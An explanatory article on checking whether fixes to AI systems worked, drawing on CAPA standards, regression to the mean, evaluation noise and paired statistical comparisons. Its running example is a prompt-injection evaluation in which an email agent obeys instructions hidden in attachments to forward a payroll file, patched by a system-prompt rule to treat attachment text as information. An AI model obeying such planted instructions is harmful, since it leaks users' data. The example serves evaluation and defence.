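# Checking whether a fix worked: re-evaluating AI systems after corrective action

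## What a check after a fix has to establish

An effectiveness check tests whether a change fixed the fault it was meant to fix. The term comes from industrial quality management, and developers of AI systems now face the same problem. They test their systems with evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a rule for judging the results. After a weak result, meaning one bad enough to make the organisation act, somebody changes the system and runs the evaluation again. The second score is often higher, but how much that proves depends on how the two evaluations were set up and which claim the organisation wants to make.

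Suppose a company has an AI agent, a language model that can use tools, which reads and answers office email. In a safety evaluation, testers give the agent 100 mailboxes, each with an instruction hidden in an attachment, such as an order to forward the payroll file to an outside address. The agent should ignore the hidden instruction and finish its user's task, but it obeys the instruction in 30 mailboxes. The developer then adds a sentence to the system prompt, the standing text the model receives before every task, telling the agent to treat text in attachments as information and never as a command. A month later the testers repeat the evaluation, and the agent obeys in 12 mailboxes.

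"The fix worked" could now mean any of these:

1. The developer carried out the change.
2. The score is better.
3. The change made the score better.
4. The cause of the fault is gone.

Each can be true while the next is false. For example, logs can show that the model received the new sentence in every task, but the agent can keep failing in 30 mailboxes because models do not reliably follow every line of a long prompt.

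The score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the prompt. The supplier of the underlying model may have replaced it during that month with a version that resists planted orders better, in which case the old prompt would have scored 12 as well. Part of the gain may be luck, since a result picked out for being bad tends to be followed by a less bad one (regression to the mean).

The new sentence may also have reduced the failures without fixing the underlying fault, which is that the agent cannot reliably tell its user's wishes from text it happens to read. The sentence mentions attachments, so an agent that has learned from it to distrust attachments may still obey the same order in a calendar invitation or on a web page. The evaluation would not reveal this even if the failures had dropped to zero.

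The items on the list don't always build on one another, though. A fix can remove the cause while the score stays poor, if a second fault produces the same failures. For example, the agent might now ignore every planted order, but a bug in its email tool might still attach the payroll file to outgoing replies.

### How an evaluation produces a score

An AI evaluation has four parts. The tasks are the situations the system must handle, here the 100 mailboxes. The configuration is everything around the model that affects its score: the prompts, the tools, the amount of reasoning it may do, the sampling settings, the time limits and the hardware. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output passes. The fourth part is repeated runs, which are needed because one attempt at each task gives only a rough idea of how the system usually behaves.

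The same system scores differently from run to run mainly because a language model chooses each next fragment of text at random, weighted by probability. These differences grow in an agent, where opening a different file first may change every later step. Scores also vary because websites and other tools do not always return the same thing, a busy server can use up the time limit, and a grader that is itself a language model may give the same output different grades.

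If the agent had a 30% chance of obeying the planted order in each mailbox, independently of the others, the number of failures in 100 mailboxes would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. Roughly 95% of runs of the unchanged agent would then end with between 21 and 39 failures. The spread is narrower if the agent always fails in some mailboxes and never in others, because the results in those mailboxes don't vary between runs. This kind of variation alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 30 to 12, but it could plausibly explain a fall from 30 to 25.

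### Corrective action in quality management

Factories, laboratories and medical device makers developed a routine for this situation, called corrective and preventive action (CAPA), long before AI evaluations existed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) keeps a common text for all its management standards. A draft revision of that text, *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (2023), defines a nonconformity as "non-fulfilment of a requirement" and corrective action as "action to eliminate the cause(s) of a nonconformity and to prevent recurrence". A correction repairs only the instance that somebody found, as blocking the one outside address would in the email case. GHTF (2010), guidance from an international group of medical device regulators, distinguishes corrective action from preventive action, which aims to stop a fault before it first occurs.

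Two quality consultants, Rodríguez-Pérez and Peña-Rodríguez (2021), describe the routine as a closed loop with three phases. First, the organisation contains the immediate damage and looks for the root cause. It then plans interim measures where needed and a permanent action for each root cause. Finally, it evaluates whether the actions worked and closes the case only if they did. The consultants write that organisations often overlook this last phase.

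Organisations often overlook whether a fix worked because they check only whether it was carried out. Verifying implementation means confirming that the organisation did what it planned, while verifying effectiveness means confirming that the action achieved its purpose. Rodríguez-Pérez and Peña-Rodríguez find that some organisations record evidence of implementation as evidence of effectiveness. Their example is staff training, for which the only record in most organisations is the attendance sheet. A signed sheet proves only that people attended. Likewise, the saved copy of the new prompt in the email case is evidence only of implementation.

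They want a plan for the check to name an action, a timeframe and a metric. "The corrective action was implemented" does not meet that requirement. Their example of an adequate plan is to observe 15 workers over the next two months, five picked at random from each shift, and to count the action as effective if all 15 follow the procedure for protective equipment. Before anyone sees the new score, an equivalent plan for the email agent would set the number of mailboxes, the date and the maximum number of failures allowed.

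Practitioners disagree about what should count as success. The University of Miami's *Follow-up Reviews and Effectiveness Checks* separates the review of implementation from the effectiveness check, as the consultants Rodríguez-Pérez and Peña-Rodríguez advise. The university considers a plan successful if the original observations have not come back. The consultants reject that criterion, although most participants in their training courses give it when asked. A symptom that returns may have a different root cause, so the organisation has to investigate again before it can blame the old action. If the symptom stays away, the original cause may still be producing different symptoms elsewhere. The consultants' position is stronger, because an agent that stopped obeying instructions in attachments but started obeying instructions in calendar invitations would pass Miami's check.

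### What the standards require

Clause 10.2 of ISO 9001:2015, the general standard for quality management, requires an organisation that finds a nonconformity to "review the effectiveness of any corrective action taken", as quoted in deGRANDSON's *Checking the Effectiveness of Corrective Action*. deGRANDSON, a training firm, says that organisations rarely do this well and that some ignore it. This fits the consultants' experience, though neither they nor deGRANDSON gives figures.

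A new edition, ISO 9001:2026, was published on 16 September 2026. Global ACI, the international body that set the timetable for accreditation, allows three years for the transition, and from 31 March 2028 certifiers may issue new accredited certificates only to the new edition. Organisations must still review the effectiveness of corrective action, and clause 10.2 has only editorial changes, according to the clause-by-clause comparison in Advisera's *ISO 9001:2015 vs. ISO 9001:2026*. The revision to clause 6.3, on planning changes, matters more here because organisations must now also consider how they will monitor and evaluate a change's effectiveness and review its results. They do this while planning the change, when it is still easy to record a baseline, meaning the measured performance of the unchanged system.

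The standard for medical devices is ISO 13485, whose 2016 edition ISO confirmed as current on 31 October 2025 (Greenlight Guru, *ISO 13485*). Clause 8.5.2 requires manufacturers to eliminate the causes of nonconformities "without undue delay", with action proportionate to the nonconformities' effects (quoted in In Compliance Magazine, *A Guide to Medical Device Corrective Action and Preventative Action (CAPA)*). They need a written procedure for reviewing nonconformities, determining their causes, deciding whether action is necessary, and planning it. They must also verify that the action does not harm the device's safety, performance or regulatory compliance, and review whether the action was effective (*ISO 13485:2016 REFERENCE*, an online transcription).

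The duty to check whether a fix caused harm also applies to AI. A prompt that makes an email agent suspicious of attachments may also stop it from reading an invoice that its user asked it to pay, and the agent would still pass an evaluation made up only of planted instructions.

This wording now has legal force in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), in effect since 2 February 2026, incorporates ISO 13485:2016 by reference into the rules for device manufacturers. The agency considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, so the duty is not much heavier. Inspections have changed more, because the FDA dropped its earlier inspection technique on the same day and its investigators may now read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews that the old rule exempted. If ISO revises the standard, the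 new text will enter US law only if the FDA amends the regulation through rulemaking.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same routine to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), follows ISO's common structure, so corrective action is in clause 10.2, as in ISO 9001. Cyberday's *Nonconformity and corrective action*, a compliance vendor's summary of the clause, lists the duties: find the root causes, look for similar weaknesses elsewhere, act in proportion to the effects, validate that the action was effective, and keep evidence of the nonconformity, the actions and their outcomes.

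So an AI developer certified to this standard has to check that its fixes work, but the standards don't specify how to show that a fix caused the improvement. ISO's common text defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". This definition doesn't require the activities to have caused the results. The email company could meet it if the prompt was added as planned and failures fell below the target, even if something else caused the drop.

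Practical advice also omits how often the fault appeared before the fix, which affects how much confidence a run of good results justifies. Rodríguez-Pérez and Peña-Rodríguez recommend waiting for at least ten repetitions of the process, because four or five good ones may be chance, and they hold that ten good results justify confidence that the action worked. But a useless action would be followed by ten clean repetitions about 3% of the time if the fault used to appear in 30% of repetitions (0.7¹⁰), and about 60% of the time if it used to appear in 5% (0.95¹⁰).

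In a factory this may do little harm. When a worn die stamps oversized parts and its replacement stamps good ones, an engineer can measure both dies and see why. Nobody can inspect a sentence in a prompt that way, and the model's supplier, the testers and the developer may all have changed something between the two evaluations.

### Attribution and the missing comparison

Attribution means showing that a particular change produced an observed improvement. The effect of the change is the difference between the changed system's score and the score the system would have got without the change, at the same time and under the same conditions. Because single runs vary, both scores are best understood as averages over many runs.

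The first evaluation does not supply the second of those scores, because it took place earlier. Write A for the failures of the old version in the first evaluation, B for the failures of the new version in the second, and C for the failures that the old version would have had in the second. Then:

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B)

The left side is the observed improvement. On the right, C − B is the effect of the change, and A − C is the part of the improvement that would have happened anyway. In the email case, A is 30 and B is 12, an improvement of 18. If the developer now puts the old prompt back into a copy of the agent, runs it on the same day as the new one, and counts 17 failures, then C is 17, and 13 of the 18 would have come without the new sentence. The remaining five are the best estimate of the sentence's effect, but with one run of 100 mailboxes on each side, a difference of five could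 easily be chance.

A harder test can also hide an improvement. If the testers had written more persuasive planted orders for the second evaluation, both evaluations could have ended with 30 failures even though the new prompt was better. If the old prompt would have failed on 41 of the new orders, the added sentence prevented 11 failures. A developer who compared only the two totals might have discarded the new prompt as useless.

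In most fields, C cannot be measured directly. A school that adopts a new reading programme cannot teach the same pupils the same year again without it, and a hospital cannot treat the same patients again under last year's protocol. They have to estimate C from other schools and other patients, who differ in ways that are hard to measure. An AI developer can often measure C directly, provided the old model, prompt and tools are still available, by running the unchanged system alongside the new one. Both can attempt the same tasks with the same grader, as many times as the budget allows.

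The unchanged version may no longer be available to test after a fix. A supplier may have withdrawn the old model, or nobody may have saved the old configuration. Some systems continue learning while in use, a feature that ISO/IEC asks organisations to treat with special care. The unchanged version of such a system exists only if somebody stored a copy before the fix.

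## How a bad score recovers by itself

Regression to the mean can raise the score after a weak result even if nobody has changed anything. A low score tends to come partly from a weak system and partly from an unlucky run, and the bad luck does not carry over to the next run. Unusually good scores tend to drop for the same reason, but organisations mostly make fixes after bad scores, when the next score is most likely to rise anyway.

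### The formula

Suppose a company runs the same test, scored from 0 to 100, on many similar agents. Each agent has a true level, meaning the average it would get over a very large number of runs. A single score is that level plus noise:

first score = true level + noise in the first run

second score = true level + noise in the second run

The true level is the same in both lines because nobody has changed the agent. The noise averages zero, and the noise in one run is independent of the noise in the next. Scores therefore differ between agents partly because the agents differ and partly because of luck. Reliability, written r, is the share of the variance (the squared standard deviation) that comes from real differences:

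r = variance of true levels / (variance of true levels + variance of noise)

An agent's two scores have only the true level in common, so their covariance equals the variance of true levels. Dividing that covariance by the variance of the first scores gives the slope of the best straight-line forecast of the second score from the first, and this slope is r. The forecast is:

expected next score = mean + r × (first score − mean)

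The mean is the average score of all the agents. If r is 1, there is no noise and an agent should repeat its score. If r is 0, the agents are equally good, and the mean is the best forecast for each.

Suppose the mean is 80, the true levels have a standard deviation of 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. Then r = 16 / (16 + 9) = 0.64. For an agent that scored 70, the forecast is 80 + 0.64 × (70 − 80) = 73.6, a recovery of 3.6 points with nothing changed. If levels and noise both follow a bell curve, the second score has a standard deviation of √(25 × (1 − 0.64²)), or about 3.8, around that forecast, so 95% of second scores would fall between about 66 and 81. A developer who made a useless change after the score of 70 would see a higher score about five times out of six, and a gain of five points or more over a third of the time.

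Companies often set a threshold and act on every system below it. A similar formula gives the average recovery of such a group. Write c for the cut-off, s for the standard deviation of all the first scores, and z for (c − mean) / s. Then:

expected rise of the group = (1 − r) × s × φ(z) / Φ(z)

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z. With a cut-off of 75 in the example, s is 5 and z is −1, so the expected rise is 0.36 × 5 × 0.242 / 0.159, or about 2.7 points. The agents below the cut-off, about 16% of them, would go from an average of 72.4 to an average of 75.1. As a group they failed the threshold, and as a group they would just pass it next time without any work on them.

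### Re-running only the failures

Single tasks recover in the same way. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, and an agent passes half of them with probability 0.9 each and the other half with probability 0.3 each. The table shows the expected results of running this agent twice without changing it.

| | 100 easier tasks | 100 harder tasks | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail in the first run | 10 | 70 | 80 |
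| ...and pass in the second | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Pass in the first run | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| ...and fail in the second | 9 | 21 | 30 |

A developer who saves money by re-running only the 80 failures will see about 30 of them pass, and may wrongly report that the fix repaired 30 faults and raised the score from 120 to 150. A full second run would also show about 30 tasks that passed before and now fail, leaving the score at about 120. The two groups are about equal in size because a task with pass probability p has the same chance, p × (1 − p), of going from fail to pass as from pass to fail.

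The email agent from the previous section would look even better. If it had a 30% chance of obeying the planted order in each mailbox, re-running the 30 failed mailboxes with the old prompt would produce only about nine failures.

The forecast formula gives the same answer for tasks as counting does. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the mean is 0.6. The pass probabilities have a variance of 0.09 and the noise has an average variance of 0.15, so r is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.15) = 0.375. A failed task then has a 0.6 + 0.375 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.375 chance of passing next time, so 30 of the 80 failed tasks are expected to pass. In general, a failed task's chance of passing on a re-run is the overall pass rate times (1 − r).

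That makes it possible to calculate the recovery from published reliability figures. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question of two tests: FRAMES, whose questions need facts from several documents, and GAIA, whose questions need reasoning and tools. On a sample of 50 FRAMES questions, GPT-5 with web search was right 77% of the time, with an r of about 0.50, so about 39% of its failures would have passed on a re-run. On the middle level of GAIA, the same system was right 54% of the time, with an r of 0.745, so only about 14% of its failures would have passed. These values of r describe differences between tasks for one system, so they cannot be used in the forecast of a system's total score, which needs the differences between systems.

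Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, re-ran five unchanged agents on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional work. They ran each agent five more times on each task and compared the new scores with the recorded ones. On some tasks, the repeats fell into more than one of the bands "pass", "partial" and "fail". For those tasks, the repeats scored between 0.27 and 0.67 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the recorded result was a failure, and between 0.12 and 0.31 lower when it was a pass.

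The direction of change is partly built into this calculation, because a recorded failure can only move up and the averages leave out tasks that stayed in one band. The average over all 50 tasks is better evidence. It rose by no more than 0.03 for any agent, while recorded failures got better and recorded passes got worse.

In some tests, nearly every case that fails in one run passes in another. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one model five times with identical settings, and the overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. Of the 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, 16 passed in some runs and failed in others, and one failed every time. A developer who reran the failures from a single run after a fix would have seen some of them pass even if the fix had done nothing.

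The type of error also affects whether it recurs. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test for data-science agents, mistakes in data-science method that occurred once came back in all three runs 52% of the time, compared with 36% for mistakes in reasoning and only 8% for tool and runtime errors. If a programmer adds code to handle crashes after one bad run, many of those crashes would probably have disappeared without it.

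### How noisy AI evaluations are

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus made the largest measurement of noise in total scores. They ran coding agents ten times in each of 12 configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real software. The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the best and worst runs of a configuration were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. In one configuration the model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9%, but its worst run scored 21.4%. A developer who saw that run first could expect a rerun to score 2.5 points higher on average, without any change to the system.

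Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely next fragment of text each time, did not remove the noise, because small numerical differences in the computation remain. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero that were identical for the first 93 fragments of the model's reasoning. The agent then searched a particular file in one run and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

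How much a bad score recovers by itself depends on the noise and on how much the systems really differ. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents at making programs run faster, compared eight models over three rounds. The standard deviation between rounds was 0.6 to 3.9 points, while the models' average scores ranged from about 12 to 36. These figures imply a correlation between rounds (r) of about 0.9, so a model that scored ten points below the average in one round should still be about nine points below it in the next.

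In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied systems whose scores were much closer together. They had three coding agents, each with two different models, improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Among runs that followed the rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Here r is only about 0.1, so if one run of a pairing scores 0.02 below the overall average, the best forecast for its next run is about 0.002 below.

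Successive versions of one agent usually resemble each other more than eight different models do. A developer comparing versions should therefore expect a low r unless the test is large or is run many times.

### The Connecticut speeding crackdown

Governments had the same problem long before AI developers did. In 1955, Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that convicted speeders would lose their licences for 30 days for a first offence, 60 days for a second and indefinitely for a third (Glass, 1968, *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*). Deaths fell to 284 in 1956. Ribicoff credited the programme with saving 40 lives, a reduction of 12.3%, and called it "definitely worthwhile".

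In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Donald Campbell put the two years into a longer series, from 1951 to 1959. Deaths had been going up and down well before the crackdown. The fall in 1956 was the largest of the series, but only by a trivial margin, and it was smaller than the rises of 1953 and 1955. The most striking change was the jump in 1955, which Campbell thought had very probably caused the crackdown. A record year tends to be followed by a lower one, so regression to the mean explains at least part of the fall of 40 deaths. The series was too short to calculate how much.

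Campbell still found that the crackdown had some effect. Annual deaths did not rise in any of the years after it. The death rate in four neighbouring states also fell in 1956, which suggests shared causes such as weather or safer cars, but Connecticut's rate fell faster than theirs over the following years. Glass compared the monthly figures and found a statistically significant shift. So the governor was probably right that the programme helped, but comparing 324 deaths with 284 was poor evidence for that and did not show how much it helped.

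Campbell also had ironic advice for officials who need a success whether or not their programme works. They should start in the worst year and the worst place. An AI team that demonstrates a new safety technique on its lowest-scoring product is following this advice, perhaps without knowing it.

### Chile's 900 Schools Program

In Connecticut nobody could say how much of the improvement was regression. In Chile, Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2003) separated regression from the effect of a school programme in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions that Use Test Scores*. The programme, P-900, began in 1990 and gave government help to about 900 schools with low test scores. The schools got building repairs, textbooks and small classroom libraries, and later teacher training and after-school tutoring. Officials chose them mainly by the average score of their fourth-grade pupils in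 1988, with a separate cut-off for each of the country's 13 regions.

The programme had a reputation as a success, and in a simple comparison, scores rose more in P-900 schools than in other schools, by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations depending on the subject and period. But a school's average score varies from year to year, because each year brings a different group of pupils and because illness or nearby building work can disrupt a test day. Some schools were among the lowest in 1988 because they had a bad year.

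To find out how much this mattered, Chay and colleagues ran a similar comparison on years before P-900 began. They took 1,565 schools with scores from both 1984 and 1988 and labelled the lowest fifth in 1984 as "treated". By 1988 these schools had gained 3.5 points more in mathematics than the rest. The same calculation for the real programme, from 1988 to 1992, gave 3.35 points. The yearly averages are also consistent with low scores recovering by themselves. The gap between the schools later chosen for P-900 and the others was about 10 points in 1984, widened to about 14 in 1988, when scores determined which schools got help, and was back to about 10 in 1990.

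They then used regression discontinuity, a method for cases where a strict cut-off decides who gets help. Campbell explains it with scholarships. Students with better marks win scholarships and do better in later life, but they would have done better anyway. If scholarships were instead awarded by lottery among students very close to the cut-off, any later difference between winners and losers would be due to the scholarship. Regression discontinuity estimates the result of that lottery without holding it, by comparing students just above the cut-off with those just below.

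In Chile, a school slightly below its regional cut-off and one slightly above had nearly the same score in 1988, and on average the same share of bad luck in it. Both should recover by about the same amount. If the school below the line gains clearly more, the programme is the likely reason. Chay and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

gain = a + b × (1 if in P-900, otherwise 0) + f(1988 score) + error

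The smooth curve f accounts for the recovery expected at each starting score. The remaining jump, b, is the estimated effect of the programme.

From 1988 to 1990 there was no jump. The apparent gain in mathematics fell from 2.2 points to 0.3 once the equation included the 1988 score. From 1988 to 1992 a jump of about two points, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations, remained. Among the 392 schools within two points of their cut-off, the estimates for the two subjects were between 1.3 and 2.1 points. So P-900 did raise scores, but by much less than people had believed. The lack of a jump in 1990 doesn't show that the early help was useless in the long run, because the pupils tested that year had been in the programme for only one year, and the training and tutoring came later.

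The method depends on officials keeping to the cut-off, but in Chile they dropped some schools that were very small, remote or badly managed. Chay and colleagues dealt with this mainly by using only urban schools with at least 15 fourth-graders, where a school's score predicted whether it was treated about 90% of the time. The estimate also applies only to schools near the cut-off, and the very weakest schools may have gained more or less.

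A company with hundreds of deployed agents could use the same design. If it repaired every agent that scored below 75 and left the rest alone, it could compare the later gains of agents that scored just below 75 with the gains of agents that scored just above. A company with only a handful of agents would have too few near 75 to compare.

### Taking a fresh baseline

A developer who still has the unchanged system can run it again to get a baseline. The score that triggered the action should never be the baseline, because somebody picked it for being low. A fresh score isn't selected that way, so bad luck is no more likely than usual. In the first example, the agent that scored 70 would get about 73.6 on a fresh run, with or without a useless fix. Comparing the result with the original 70 would make the useless fix look like a 3.6-point gain, although its average gain over a fresh run is zero.

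One fresh run removes the bias but not the noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so a five-point gain could easily be luck. Averaging four runs of each version reduces this to about 2.1 points. For tests like SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of each version, and a one-point gain about 36.

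The developer should decide on the number of fresh runs beforehand and use all of them. Suppose a team re-runs the old system and goes ahead with the fix only if the new score is also bad. The team has then selected that second score for being low too, so it needs another run, made after the decision, as its baseline. Selection can also bias the score of the fixed system. If a team tries five equally useless fixes with one run each and keeps the best, the winner's score will be about 3.5 points too high on average when the noise is 3, so the winner needs a fresh run as well.

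A fault may be too dangerous to leave in place while someone measures a baseline. In that case, the company can immediately take the system out of service or block the harmful action, and run the baseline tests on a copy of the old version.

The re-run should cover all the tasks, because some that passed before may now fail. If the budget allows only the failed tasks, the old system has to attempt them again too. In the 200-task example, it would pass about 30 of the 80 tasks it failed the first time. If the new version passes 45, the fix accounts for about 15 of them, but the re-run won't show what the fix broke among the other 120 tasks.

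Tasks that the old system has never solved need the same caution. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, included 83 tasks that the unchanged agent failed in all eight runs. Modified versions made 664 attempts at these tasks and solved seven of the tasks at least once. The study does not credit the modifications for these successes. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time will still fail it in all eight runs 43% of the time (0.9⁸), so the old agent would probably also solve a few of these tasks for the first time if it were run again.

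Earlier results also help, and they require no new testing if somebody kept them. Campbell advised officials to look at the years before a reform and ask whether ordinary ups and downs plus one extreme year could explain the improvement. If so, he would have delayed the reform by a year or two so the decision depended less on one bad figure. For an AI system, a few more runs can often replace that wait.

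When the old version is gone and only its bad score is left, the only remaining option is to shrink that score towards the mean with the forecast formula. In the example, a repaired agent that scores 78 seems to have gained eight points over its old score of 70. The gain is only 4.4 points over the shrunken baseline of 73.6, and 78 is well inside the range of 66 to 81 expected without any repair. The accuracy of this correction depends on the comparison group. If the agent scored 70 because an update had broken its email tool, it no longer belongs with the healthy agents that average 80, and pulling its score towards theirs would hide part of a real repair.

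### When the effect is small

Regression to the mean matters little when the noise is small beside the real differences. Large test sets help, because four times as many tasks roughly halve the standard deviation of the noise. So do repeated runs, since the average of k runs has only 1/k of the noise variance:

r for an average of k runs = variance of true levels / (variance of true levels + variance of noise / k)

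Averaging four runs instead of using one raises r in the first example from 0.64 to 0.88. An agent that averaged 70 over four runs should then average 71.2 next time, a recovery of 1.2 points, compared with 3.6 points after a single run with the same score. If the second evaluation uses new tasks, the random selection of tasks adds noise that you can't detect by re-running the old ones, much as each new class of pupils did in Chile.

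A fault that appears every time is unlikely to disappear by chance. An agent with even a 30% chance of passing a task would fail eight runs in a row only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). Similarly, random variation of a few points cannot explain a drop from 80 to 40, so something has broken. If a repair then brings the score back to 80, regression to the mean is not a plausible explanation for the recovery.

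Some current systems also give very steady scores. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-operation tasks five times each and got the same score in all five runs on 48 of them. A bad result on one of those 48 tasks would very likely have recurred on a re-run. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found similar steadiness in models that choose and fill in calls to software tools at temperature zero. Further runs with identical prompts added almost no information, but rewording the prompts changed the results about 11 to 58 times as much as re-running did. On such a test, a steady score is reassuring only if the second evaluation uses the same wording as the first.

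## Running the old and the new system side by side

A fresh baseline is most useful when the old version runs alongside the new one on the same tasks. In this paired comparison, neither version can score higher because it got easier tasks, and an outside change, such as a slower website, affects both.

### The basic re-run

A developer can do this in five steps:

1. Freeze both versions, including the model, prompts, tools and settings.
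2. Choose the tasks and the number of runs per task.
3. Run both versions in the same period on the same machines, switching between them so that a busy hour slows both.
4. Grade every output with the same grader, without revealing which version produced it.
5. Compare the results task by task.

The choice of machine can affect a model's score. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested how training on bad advice changes the behaviour of small models. Scores of the same unmodified model differed by up to about three percentage points between server instances. A developer who ran the old version on one instance and the new version on another could mistake such a gap for the effect of a fix.

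Suppose each version attempts 500 tasks once. The old version passes 300 and the new one 325:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| Old version fails | 45 | 155 | 200 |
| Total | 325 | 175 | 500 |

Write n for the number of tasks, b for the tasks fixed (45) and c for the tasks broken (20). Then:

gain = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

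The standard error is the standard deviation the gain would have if the developer repeated the whole comparison many times. Each task scores +1 if fixed, −1 if broken and 0 if nothing changed, and the gain is the average of these scores. If b of the n tasks were fixed and c were broken, the scores have a variance of (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)². Dividing that variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error.

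Here the gain is 25/500, or 5 points, and the standard error is √(65 − 1.25)/500, or 1.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 2 to about 8 points. If the developer treated the runs as unrelated samples, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4/500 + 0.65 × 0.35/500), or 3.1 points, and the interval would run from about −1 to 11 points, which includes the possibility of no improvement.

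Pairing the two versions' results task by task makes the comparison more precise, because mostly the same tasks are easy or hard for both, and that shared variation cancels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain in precision "free", since it needs no extra runs. Pairing requires the result of every task, so an organisation that stored only the two totals cannot use it.

McNemar's test uses the same counts to assess whether chance alone could explain the split between fixed and broken tasks. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two language models this way, explains that tasks on which both systems agree carry no information about which is better. If neither version is better, each task on which they disagree is equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 45 to 20 would then occur about 0.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation.

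The test can detect very little when few tasks change result. If five tasks are fixed and none broken, chance alone would produce a split that uneven 6% of the time, so at least six tasks must change to get below the usual 5% limit. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect the limits of their authorisation, has only 45 paired scenarios. If ten of them changed result, at least nine would have to be fixes to show an improvement, a net gain of 18 percentage points.

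The same problem affects the comparison of the email agent's 17 failures with the old prompt and 12 with the new one. If the new prompt fixed nine mailboxes and broke four, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

### Changes that happen without a fix

Some of the "fixed" and "broken" tasks would have changed result even without the fix, as the earlier re-runs of unchanged agents showed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged model twice on 200 mathematics problems at temperature zero, attempting each problem once per run. Six problems went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, mainly because the server processes many requests together. In a further test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

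If 7.5% of results also changed by chance in the 500-task example, that would account for about 37 of the 65 changes. Chance changes cancel on average, so 5 points is still a fair estimate of the gain. But the developer cannot tell from one run which of the 45 tasks the fix repaired, or whether it damaged any of the 20.

Repeated runs make the results of individual tasks more reliable. When Xu and colleagues judged each problem by its pass rate over 128 attempts, only one of the 200 problems appeared to change. To find which problems had really changed after training, they compared each problem's new pass count with its combined results from all the runs of the untrained model, and corrected for the number of problems tested. They found no changes when they applied this method to further runs of the untrained model.

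Running the old version against itself is also a good check on the procedure, because the true difference is zero. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. The two samples typically differed by about three points on questions about self-interest, but the 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in only 2 of the 40 cases, which is the 5% expected. A developer whose intervals exclude zero much more often has probably missed a source of noise. One comparison is not enough, though. Xu and colleagues' rule for counting newly solved problems gave no false results in one comparison of the untrained model with itself, but had a false rate of 5.8% over 110 comparisons.

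### Repeated runs and related tasks

When each task is run several times, the developer subtracts the old version's pass rate on each task from the new version's. The average of these differences is the gain, and their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks is its standard error. Treating five runs of 500 tasks as 2,500 separate tasks would be wrong, because runs of the same task tend to have the same result.

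More runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. With k runs of each version per task:

standard error = √((D + N / k) / n)

D is the variance of the fix's true effect across tasks. It is large if the fix helps some tasks a lot and harms others. N is the run-to-run variance of the old version plus that of the new one, averaged over tasks. Once N / k is much smaller than D, further runs of the same tasks are nearly useless and the developer needs more tasks.

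The same quantities show how large a test has to be. To detect a true gain of size g 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gain, the developer needs:

n = 7.85 × (D + N / k) / g²

D is 1/9 in two of Miller's examples. In the first, there is no run-to-run noise, and detecting a three-point gain takes about 969 tasks. In the second, N is 1/3, and going from one run to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gain on 198 tasks from 13.2 points to 7.5.

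Pairing and repeated runs together can detect smaller differences than either can alone. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison with one run each to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing may help even more with two versions of one system, which are usually more alike than two different models.

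Related tasks also contain less information than their number suggests. If ten mailboxes use the same wording for the planted order, a prompt that defeats this wording may fix all ten at once. The developer should group such tasks, add up the differences from the average within each group, and calculate the standard error from the group totals:

standard error = √(sum over groups of (group total)²) / n

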